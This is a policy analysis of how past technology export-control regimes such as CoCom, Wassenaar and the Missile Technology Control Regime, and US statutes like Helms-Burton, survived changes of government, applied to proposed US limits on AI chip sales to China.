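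Researchers have tried to separate the effect of a treaty from governments' reasons for joining it, with mixed results. Beth Simmons's study of the duty not to restrict payments for trade became the main test case. In 2005 Jana von Stein reanalysed the question with a model of why governments accept the duty, and much of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had accepted the duty with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

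The diplomatic penalty that Schmidt found appeared only after countries had announced they were leaving a treaty. This is good evidence against a related claim by some scholars, that leaving is only a symptom of changed interests and has no effect of its own. But it does not show that the treaty had changed its members' behaviour before the announcement.

Changes of government are a better test of durability than overall withdrawal rates, because a new government inherits agreements it did not choose and may not share its predecessor's reasons for joining. The alliance study by Leeds and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence of durability than the rarity of withdrawals. Some selection bias remains, because a government may sign only agreements that it expects its opponents to accept as well.

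### A costly agreement between rivals

An agreement between the United States and China to limit advanced chips or the training of powerful AI systems would have little in common with most of the commitments in these datasets. Each side would give up something valuable and worry that the other was cheating. If only those two countries belonged to it, the counts of multilateral treaties and organisations would not include it. A multilateral treaty usually continues when one member leaves, but a two-country treaty ends, as the ABM Treaty did.

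Several findings suggest that the risk of a country leaving an AI agreement would be well above average. Gibler and Nieman found that alliances formed during conflicts were particularly unreliable, so an AI agreement signed in a crisis may be too. If only a handful of countries made the agreement, nearly every member would be a founder, and founders' exits are the ones associated with an organisation's death. Declining powers also tend to leave, which could matter because the balance of power in AI might shift within a year or two. A government losing ground might threaten to leave while it still had something to bargain with.

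It is less clear whether strict enforcement would drive members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link between tough enforcement and withdrawal, but other research they cite finds more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority. Governments that dislike strict rules may never join, which could hide a real effect.

The alliance study suggests, though only weakly, that a change of leadership in Beijing would endanger the agreement more than one in Washington. Countries usually make alliances with friends, so the finding may not apply to an agreement between rivals. A new American President might also have promised voters that the US would leave the agreement.

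There are too few agreements of this kind to estimate how often they fail. The low withdrawal rates are more relevant to modest AI commitments, such as a common testing standard or a body that collects incident reports, which require little that governments would not do anyway. For a demanding agreement between rivals, the risk that a government violates it while remaining a member is at least as serious as the risk of formal withdrawal.

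## Which technology-control regimes outlived the governments that made them?

The closest precedents for an agreement on AI chips are arrangements in which governments coordinated limits on exports of sensitive technology. Four have lasted 30 to 51 years, each through at least five changes of American President, although none is a treaty. Their members wrote shared control lists into national law, and in one case the controls outlasted the committee that drew up the lists. But governments often loosened a control once it became expensive, usually while keeping the arrangement in place.

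### CoCom, a committee without a treaty

In November 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), part of a study for Congress, found that CoCom was based on neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that its members had probably never put their understanding in writing. CoCom had no power to punish members that broke its rules.

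According to Lipson's *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (1999), CoCom had about 20 staff and met weekly in the basement of a US embassy annex in Paris. It kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Members had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing system. Selling a listed item to the Soviet bloc required an exception, which also needed unanimous approval, so any member could block another's sale.

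The members rarely used this veto. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and refused 31, with the United States objecting in 30 of those cases. A government could also override a refusal by citing its national interest. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened only about a dozen times in 30 years, though governments often kept their most awkward cases away from the committee.

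West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if anyone tried to make it a formal organisation. France would not acknowledge it publicly, and national parliaments would have had to debate the embargo. Having no treaty was therefore probably an advantage for CoCom. Governments could hardly keep an AI chip agreement that quiet today, because a single licensing decision can move Nvidia's share price.

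CoCom operated under ten US presidents, from Truman to Clinton, and through six changes of party. It faced a harder test in France in 1981, when François Mitterrand became the first Socialist president of the Fifth Republic and brought Communists into his cabinet. France stayed in CoCom, and French officials had predicted in 1979 that a new government of the left or the right would keep much the same policy.

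CoCom's controls changed a great deal. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958. The value of the exceptions members approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and American companies accounted for about half of the requests. The CIA attributed the loosening partly to the Soviet Union's growing ability to make the goods and partly to new suppliers outside CoCom.

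One set of CoCom controls failed early. During the Korean War the members agreed to treat China more strictly than the Soviet Union, but Britain abandoned the stricter rules in 1957 and others followed. The United States kept its own trade embargo on China until 1971, through two more presidencies and into a third. The national executive control outlived the international one by 14 years.

### The pipeline and the propellers

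CoCom's two best-known crises came in the 1980s. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. CoCom's rules allowed exports of oil and gas equipment, and the European allies wanted both the gas and the manufacturing orders. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence.

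Britain, France, West Germany and Italy refused to comply with Reagan's sanctions. The French government ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to deliver its compressors, and the US government retaliated by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, less than a year after he first imposed them, and announced that the allies would work on a common policy for trade with the Soviet bloc.

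Washington had tried something similar in 1962, when it asked its allies to stop selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It went through NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not follow, and the pipeline opened about a year late. Bown (2023) argues that export controls on potential military adversaries need the full engagement of allies. Both pipeline disputes support that, since the controls CoCom's members had agreed to outlasted the ones Washington tried to impose on them.

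The other crisis was a breach of rules that everyone had accepted. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's (2025) comparison of CoCom with today's chip controls, describes how the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment in violation of the rules. The French government later defended the French sale partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

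When the affair became public in 1987, Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports, and Congress later barred Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years. CoCom survived, but by then its survival was poor evidence that the embargo was working well. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet spying, smuggling and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Even so, the historian Philip Hanson thought that CoCom had "probably" slowed the Soviet military.

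### How a shared list outlasts a committee

The members agreed in November 1993 to close CoCom, and it shut on 31 March 1994. Lipson lists several reasons. Governments worried more about their companies' competitiveness, some members thought the United States dominated the committee, and Washington had come to see the embargo as an obstacle to market reform in Russia. He points out that closure was not inevitable, because NATO had lost the same enemy and carried on.

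No committee existed for more than two years, an interval some officials called "NoCom", until the successor organisation began work in July 1996. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* records that the members had agreed to keep restricting technology transfers until they settled on a replacement. They could do so because the controls were already part of their national laws. Members could apply the controls more loosely, and some may have done so, but none had to write a new system.

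The same arrangement supports today's four multilateral export control regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes their lists and guidelines as politically rather than legally binding. Members and a growing number of non-members implement them through national law. The European Union bases its common export rules on the lists.

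The United States usually puts Wassenaar decisions into effect through an ordinary BIS rule. According to WTTL's *BIS Finalizes Wassenaar Implementation*, the bureau used two rules to add the decisions of Wassenaar's December 2021 meeting to the Commerce Control List, the American list of items that may need a licence. Under American law, a new administration could withdraw those entries as easily as the AI Diffusion Rule. But it would gain less, because dozens of other governments would still have the same entries and American companies would still face them abroad. All 42 members would also have to agree to take an item off the common list.

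A shared list can set a maximum on what governments control as well as a minimum. Wolf and Weinstein note that until recently American allies' controls were largely or completely limited to items on the regimes' lists. An item that a regime failed to add could therefore stay uncontrolled, however dangerous it had become.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology. It is much looser than CoCom. It names no target country, and its members agree on a common list but decide for themselves which exports to license. It has lasted 30 years, through five changes of American president, each to a different party.

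The Wassenaar Arrangement's main difficulty is that Russia, like every other member, has a veto. During the negotiations in December 1994, the United States wanted to start without Russia, which refused to cancel contracts to sell submarines and tanks to Iran. European governments believed the arrangement would lack legitimacy and have little effect without Russia, and the United States gave way in June 1995.

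Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement to stop members from adding new technologies to the control list. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would need Russia's vote. Even before the invasion, a new technology could take up to three years to reach the list.

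Members responded by adopting the blocked controls nationally. In the first three months of 2024, France and Britain restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced semiconductor technology, and Canada, Japan and others followed. In September BIS published its own version, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Eleven countries had done so or announced that they would, which gave their companies easier access to American technology.

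These parallel controls suggest that much of Wassenaar's value lies in its technical discussions. SIPRI reported in June 2026 that members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and industrial 3D printing at Wassenaar before adopting them nationally. But the Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that decisions differed from one country to the next. A control that a government adopts alone also lacks the protection of a common list, so a new French government could drop its rule on quantum computers without breaking any agreement.

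The Wassenaar Arrangement still does routine work. At their December 2025 meeting, members revised entries on lasers, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater cameras that no longer had military significance, according to the arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They planned to mark its 30th anniversary in Vienna in December 2026. In March 2025, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. The United States, which did more than any other country to create the arrangement, remains a member but may be taking less part in it.

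### Nuclear exports: a treaty and a suppliers' club

Nuclear technology comes under both a binding treaty and a political commitment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and commits all other members to do without them. It also requires international inspection of nuclear material and equipment that members export to countries without such weapons. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device with the help of American and Canadian imports that it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes.

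The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Like CoCom, it is informal and decides by consensus, but its members now include Russia and China. In 1992 the group went further than the treaty. It agreed to withhold most nuclear goods from countries the treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, not just the ones that used the imports. This ended most nuclear trade with India, Pakistan and Israel.

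The rule lasted 16 years before the United States led a campaign to waive it for India. President George W. Bush wanted closer ties with India and had agreed in 2005 to cooperate with it on civilian nuclear power. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes the three-day meeting in Vienna in September 2008. Six countries, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted the waiver to end if India tested another weapon. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied governments by phone. The last holdouts gave in after India repeated its voluntary promise not to test, and one diplomat said the decision met with "complete silence".

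The final text provides for consultations after a test, not an automatic end to trade, and because the group works by consensus, any one member could prevent a cut-off. The unanimity requirement that had made the 1992 rule hard to remove now protects the exemption too. In return, India committed to bring its national export lists into line with the group's and to follow the group's guidelines, as cited in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008).

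The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver for India did not lead to a general collapse of the group's controls. In 2011, after seven years of debate, the members revised their rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs. World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* reports that Indian media and opposition parties attacked the change as a reversal of the waiver.

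North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and said it had only one more day to wait. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, but the dispute has had no practical effect on North Korea's weapons programme.

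North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty, which its members made permanent in 1995. That record is impressive, but most members had no serious plans to build a bomb, so much of it reflects which countries joined. North Korea's exit had little effect on the suppliers' controls, which bind sellers and need no promise from the buyer. An agreement among countries that make AI chips would have the same advantage over one that depended on China's consent.

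### How three administrations loosened the missile rules

Seven industrial countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover "Category I" systems, which can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of these systems. The regime covers cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft but exempts piloted aircraft, so its rules applied to large military drones but not to F-16 fighters.

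American drone manufacturers lobbied for years to change this. From 2017 the United States tried to persuade the other members to relax the rules for slower drones. It made a revised proposal at their October 2019 meeting in Auckland, but they did not reach consensus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the Trump administration acted alone in July 2020, announcing that it would treat some Category I drones that flew no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as less restricted Category II drones. BIS put the change into its licensing rules on 12 January 2021, eight days before President Biden took office.

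Biden kept the policy. In January 2025 his outgoing administration loosened the American guidance again, easing some exports of missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls, as CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* explains. The second Trump administration went further in September. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* reports that officials would review large drones like fighter jets, which would allow sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

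The regime has survived seven changes of President, six of them changes of party. At each of the last two, the new administration inherited a looser reading of the rules and either kept it or loosened it further. None of them left the regime, and none needed to, because the guidelines let the exporting government decide each licence. At least for drones, the regime's controls have weakened with support from both parties, even though the regime itself has lasted.

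Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible for the 2020 policy, saw it as a way to apply the presumption of denial responsibly. His argument has some force, because the founders wrote the rules before large reusable drones were common, and a government that cannot get 34 others to agree may have no other way to update them. But every other member can use the same argument for whatever it wants to sell. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* already calls for more radical reform, on the ground that many of the conditions behind the 1987 rules no longer exist.

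### Why did they last?

A common threat explains why CoCom began. NATO planned to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces with better technology, so its members had a shared reason to keep that technology from Moscow. The threat also helps explain why CoCom's control list grew during the Korean War and why the committee closed soon after the Soviet collapse. But CoCom continued through the détente of the 1970s, when most members thought the danger had receded, and Wassenaar has continued with Russia as a member. Lipson concluded that security was not the main reason many countries joined Wassenaar. The level of threat seems to affect how strict the controls are more than whether the organisation survives.

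The United States had considerable leverage at first. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but never carried out the threat. By 1955 trade with the East was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom lasted another 39 years. American pressure has also loosened controls, as it did for India in 2008. If Washington's support were essential, its partial disengagement since 2025 should be doing serious damage. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found no significant effort to dismantle the regimes during the first year of that disengagement, but one year is too short to settle the question.

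The idea that regimes last when they cost industry little fits more of the evidence. Trade with the Soviet bloc never made up more than about 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, and the exceptions system let most of the valuable sales through. Governments refused to cooperate when Washington threatened a large gas project. They waived or reinterpreted rules that stood in the way of reactor sales to India or drone sales to the Gulf. The controls that have gone longest without a dispute cover things like specialised lasers and sensors, and few companies would make much more money if they could sell these freely.

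Bureaucratic routine kept the organisations going between crises. Licensing officers in dozens of countries work from the same lists, and replacing them would be inconvenient even for a government that disliked them. This probably explains why national controls continued after CoCom closed and why Wassenaar still revises its entry on parachutes. But routine could not keep CoCom going once its main members wanted to end it, and it has not overcome Russia's veto in Wassenaar.

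The most plausible explanation is that the regimes lasted because they cost little to run and had become routine, while how much they restricted depended more on threat and American pressure. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of related organisations with overlapping members, which people remember partly because they lasted.

| Regime | Legal form | Changes of US President survived | What kept it running | What it lost in substance |
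|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | Unwritten political commitment | Nine, six of them changes of party | Shared lists, fear of the Soviet Union, little trade with the bloc | Thousands of exceptions, serious leaks, and finally the committee itself |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) | Political commitment | Five, all changes of party | Shared lists in national law, routine technical work | CoCom's veto over exports, and major list additions since 2022 |
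| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since 1975) | Political commitment | Nine, eight of them changes of party | Shared lists, wide agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons | Full inspection as a condition of trade with India |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force since 1970) | Binding treaty | Ten, eight of them changes of party | Most members did not want nuclear weapons | North Korea |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (since 1987) | Political commitment | Seven, six of them changes of party | Shared lists, each government's freedom to interpret the guidelines | The American presumption of denial for many large drones |

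### Where AI chips differ

AI chips resemble the goods on these lists because they are dual-use, officials can define them by technical thresholds, and the United States and a few allies dominate their production. Wassenaar's dual-use list has covered high-performance computers for decades.

Most of the differences from CoCom make an agreement on chips harder to sustain. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so their companies have far more to lose than CoCom's members did. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno add that the current effort has no equivalent of CoCom's regular meetings. The United States negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese companies stockpiled equipment after it announced its controls but before its partners adopted theirs. An AI chip is closer to a drone or a reactor than to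 a temperature sensor, because the industry that makes it has a strong reason to fight the control.

Slow updates are another problem. If a new entry takes three years to reach Wassenaar's list, the companies it is meant to restrain may have moved on to another generation of chips. A common list could still define broad categories and let each government set the exact threshold, but a government could then weaken its threshold without leaving the agreement, as the United States did with drones.

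Chips are also easier to hide than reactors or missiles, and a company can rent computing power in another country without importing anything. The Soviet Union obtained much Western technology despite CoCom, but its planned economy was bad at copying and using it. Chinese companies are much better at this, so an agreement that leaked as badly as CoCom did in the 1980s would probably hold China back less.

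## Can a legislature make export controls last?

CoCom's control lists outlasted the committee because its members had put them into national law. In the United States, however, most entries on the dual-use control list are BIS rules, which a President can withdraw. Congress can prevent this by codifying a rule, or writing it into a statute, so that the executive alone can no longer repeal it. A statute is therefore a third option, alongside an executive rule and an international agreement, and it needs no foreign partner.

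Codification kept one American trade restriction in force for 14 years and another for almost 38. The AI chip legislation before Congress on 9 December 2026 would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for only 18 months. The ban would therefore end before the next President takes office.

A statute is hard to repeal for the same reason it is hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators can usually block a new export ban. The same number can usually block the repeal of an existing ban, even if the President and the House want it gone.

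### Jackson-Vanik and the yearly waiver

The Jackson-Vanik amendment is an example of Congress taking a trade decision away from the President, though it covered tariffs and credit rather than exports. In 1972 the Nixon administration agreed to give Soviet goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. That year the Soviet government also began charging educated emigrants, many of them Jews, for the cost of their schooling. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 denying those low tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. President Ford signed the act in January 1975, and the Soviet government abandoned the trade agreement the same month.

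The President could waive the condition for a year at a time by reporting that a waiver would promote freer emigration. Presidents did so for China every year from 1980. After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, members of Congress repeatedly tried to end the waiver or attach human rights conditions to it. President George H. W. Bush vetoed two such bills in 1992, and later attempts failed. In 2000 Congress agreed to make China's normal tariffs permanent.

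The amendment remained law for Russia long after emigration had stopped being an issue. From 1994, Presidents certified that Russia met the test, so its goods entered at ordinary tariff rates. Congress repealed the amendment for Russia only in December 2012, after Russia had joined the WTO and American exporters risked missing the benefits. At the same time, it imposed sanctions on Russian officials over the death in custody of Sergei Magnitsky, who had accused officials of tax fraud.

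Jackson-Vanik survived five changes of party in the White House, but it had little effect on Russian trade in its last 18 years and never kept Chinese goods out after 1980. Congress had made the condition permanent but let Presidents decide how strictly to apply it.

### The Cuba embargo

Presidents had run the embargo on Cuba since 1962, mostly through proclamations and regulations. President Clinton initially opposed a bill by Senator Jesse Helms and Representative Dan Burton to write the embargo into law. In February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two civilian aircraft belonging to a Cuban-American group, killing four people, and Clinton signed the bill on 12 March.

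The Helms-Burton Act codified the US embargo on Cuba as it stood on 1 March 1996. A President can suspend it only after finding that Cuba has a transitional government that meets a list of conditions, including that it excludes Fidel and Raúl Castro. President Obama restored diplomatic relations in 2015 and asked Congress to lift the embargo, but Congress refused. He could probably have ended the embargo himself if it had still rested only on regulations.

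The Cuba embargo regulations that Congress wrote into law in 1996 included the Treasury's power to license exceptions. President Obama used that power to loosen the embargo considerably, allowing more travel, banking and telecommunications business. President Trump withdrew many of those exceptions from 2017. The statute preserved the core of the embargo, but how strict it was still depended on who was president.

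The act also lets Americans sue foreign companies that use property Cuba confiscated from them. European governments and Canada objected, and the EU began a WTO case. Congress had allowed presidents to suspend the right to sue for six months at a time, and presidents of both parties did so for more than two decades, which let the United States keep the statute without the part its allies most disliked. Trump let the right to sue take effect in May 2019.

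### Commercial satellites

Satellites are the closest precedent for AI chips, because American companies wanted to do business with China and members of Congress thought the executive was letting these companies give away military technology. By 1996 the Clinton administration had moved the licensing of commercial communications satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which is generally friendlier to exporters. That February a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. American manufacturers helped investigate the failure, and critics said their advice could also improve Chinese missiles.

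Congress reversed the transfer in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1999. The act reclassified commercial satellites as "defense articles" and returned them to State Department control (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). The change took effect in March 1999.

The stricter licensing covered sales to allies as well as to China. A European manufacturer began selling satellites without American parts, and American companies blamed the law for their loss of market share. It is hard to tell how much of that loss the law caused, since foreign competitors were improving anyway. Officials who thought the controls had gone too far could not return satellites to the earlier, looser rules on their own, because Congress had fixed their classification.

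Congress gave the President that power back in a defence act signed in January 2013, while keeping a ban on exports to China. The new rules for most commercial satellites took effect in November 2014, about 16 years after the original statute. Writing the satellite controls into statute protected them from Presidents who might have loosened them, but it also preserved parts that Congress came to regard as a mistake.

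### When the export statute expired

The Export Administration Act of 1979 had an expiry date, and Congress several times failed to renew it on time. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush refused to sign a renewal because he objected to mandatory sanctions in the bill. Congress revived the act in 1993, but it lapsed again in August 1994. Presidents then kept the controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a President regulate foreign commerce after declaring a national emergency.

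Until 2018, presidents of both parties had to renew a national emergency each year to keep export controls in force. The emergency was based partly on Congress having let the export control statute expire. In 2001 the Senate passed a replacement by 85 votes to 14, but House members who wanted tighter controls blocked it.

Relying on the emergency law weakened enforcement. For years its maximum fines were much lower than those under the lapsed act, and Commerce's investigators lost their standing police powers and had to work as specially deputised marshals.

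| Statute | What Congress put into law | What Presidents could still do | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson-Vanik amendment | No normal tariffs for communist countries that restricted emigration | Waive the condition each year, or certify that a country met it | Almost 38 years for the Soviet Union and Russia |
| Helms-Burton Act | The Cuba embargo as it stood on 1 March 1996 | License exceptions and suspend the right to sue | Still in force when Trump returned to office in 2025 |
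| Satellite controls | Commercial satellites classified as defence articles | Approve or refuse individual licences | About 14 years before Congress loosened them |
| Export Administration Act | General power to control exports, with an expiry date | Continue the controls under emergency powers | 15 years to the 1994 lapse, with earlier gaps |

### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have given American buyers priority for chips over buyers in "countries of concern", which include China (Congressional Record, 2025). Exporters would have had to certify that they had offered the chips to American customers first and had no backlog of American orders, according to Mondaq.

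The Senate passed the measure on 9 October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. The House bill had no equivalent, and Congress dropped the measure from the final version after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

CSIS's *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* called the measure protectionism, since it would have restricted even chips that the government considered safe to sell to China. It also said that American buyers faced no shortage and that paperwork would slow deliveries to everyone. If there was no shortage, exporters could have made the certification truthfully and lost little except time, which partly undercuts the paper's argument about lost sales. The charge of protectionism is harder to answer, because giving domestic buyers priority does not depend on what a foreign buyer would do with the chips.

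Senator Jim Banks's office says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the failed bill's core principles went into the January 2026 BIS rule on H200 sales. That rule does protect American orders, but BIS can remove the condition at any time.

### What the three new bills would require

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

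The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced on 30 April, would write chip limits into law. It classifies chips by "total processing performance", the measure BIS already uses. Chips scoring 21,000 or more (an H200 scores about 16,000) would be "restricted", and Commerce would have to refuse every licence to send them to China or another country of concern. The same ban would cover chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that score at least 4,800, so that Nvidia could not design another chip to score just below the limit. Other provisions would cover chips with lower scores but high performance for their size.

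Commerce could still license "covered" chips below the ban's threshold, such as the H200, but would have to send each licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before granting it. It would have to certify, among other things, that the buyer would not help a foreign military or intelligence service, that the sale would not leave American customers short of chips, and that it would not harm the American lead in total computing power. The bill would also cancel existing licences for these chips and forbid Commerce to use a general licence to approve many sales at once.

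The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January would let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30-day notice period. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that Congress has had the same power over arms sales since 1976. The April Senate bill includes the notice period but no procedure for such a vote.

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval against arms sales, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. The President can veto a resolution, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 the first Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for congressional review of arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

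But Khawam argues that the formal vote is mainly a backstop. The State Department usually consults committees in private before it gives formal notice, and a senior member can hold up a sale until officials answer the committee's concerns. A similar practice might develop for chips, but no statute requires officials to respect these holds, so an administration could abandon them as easily as any other executive practice.

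As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, and sellers would have to report signs that chips had gone to the wrong place. Its purpose is to detect chip smuggling, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Location checks would help enforce any limit on chips, but they do not determine what that limit should be.

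The MATCH Act would push allies such as the Netherlands to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China. Negotiators softened the bill, according to Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would still forbid the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China. President Reagan imposed similar sanctions over the Siberian pipeline in 1982, but dropped them within months after allies refused to comply. If Congress wrote such a ban into law without a waiver, a President could not retreat from it so quickly.

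McGuire adds that the defence bill would require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, which BIS began doing by rule in November. Codifying the requirement would stop a later administration from dropping it altogether.

### How the bills got into the defence act

The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and authorises appropriations for most US defence activities (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach measures that might not pass alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a water projects act and a forest management act. To block a single provision, a President has to veto the whole bill, and Congress can override the veto, as it did nine days after Trump vetoed the defence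 bill in December 2020.

Support for chip legislation grew after Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China. The House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 on 21 January. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied "Correct" to a social media post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority. By July, Senate leaders had agreed to add all three bills to their version of the defence act. *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said that the administration had still not publicly stated its view and that the ban on the most advanced chips had shrunk from two years to 18 months.

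Disputes over the wider act then delayed the bills for several months. Senate Democrats opposed beginning debate in July because of the Iran war and the act's cost. The House approved its own version by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In September, Democratic senators pressed Trump over the controls while he was meeting Xi Jinping (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

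The scandal over Megaspeed's suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips gave the bills their final push. Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had rehired as chief executive after his resignation in November, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in early December. Senators questioned him about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies that allegation, Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, had agreed to the bills before the hearing, allowing negotiators to include them.

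The scandal probably explains the timing better than the support, since the 42–2 committee vote came ten months earlier. That is mildly encouraging, because a law that depended only on anger at one company could lose its supporters once the story faded.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. As of 9 December neither house had voted on it, though the House could vote that week. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

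### Who objects

Nvidia opposes the chip limits because they would cost it sales. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave them out of the defence bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry. Opponents also say, as Sacks did about earlier proposals, that licensing delays help Huawei win customers. But some American AI developers support restrictions, and Khawam notes that they compete with Chinese companies that would benefit from the chips. A later attempt to repeal the limits would therefore meet some resistance within the industry, though chipmakers' sales are more directly at stake.

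*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage". A statute would make it harder to satisfy Beijing through trade talks, because the President could no longer offer Blackwell chips in return for concessions. Supporters of the ban see that as an advantage, but an administration that thought chip sales could win a useful concession, perhaps on AI safety, would see it as a loss.

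### Is an 18-month ban more durable than a rule?

While in force, the ban would be much harder to remove than a BIS rule. If Trump signed it in late December 2026, it would run until about June 2028 and cover roughly 18 of the 25 months left in his term. That would be a meaningful limit on him, since the restrictions on Blackwell chips have so far depended on his own policy.

But the ban would expire about seven months before the next President takes office in January 2029. Unless Congress renewed it, it would end under the government that created it, whereas a BIS rule with no expiry date could remain in force under the next one.

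The expiry also means that a President who wants to end the statute only has to prevent its renewal, whereas ending a rule requires withdrawing it. Supporters would need to pass an extension by mid-2028, in the middle of a presidential campaign. The annual defence bill gives them a regular opportunity to do so, but Nvidia could use the same bill to oppose it.

After the ban ended in June 2028, BIS's presumption of denial for Blackwell-class chips would still apply unless the administration withdrew it, so sales would not automatically resume. The export system similarly survived the lapse of the 1979 act. The ban therefore adds temporary protection to the rule without replacing it. A time-limited statute is more secure than a rule while it is in force, but it is a poor way to bind the next government.

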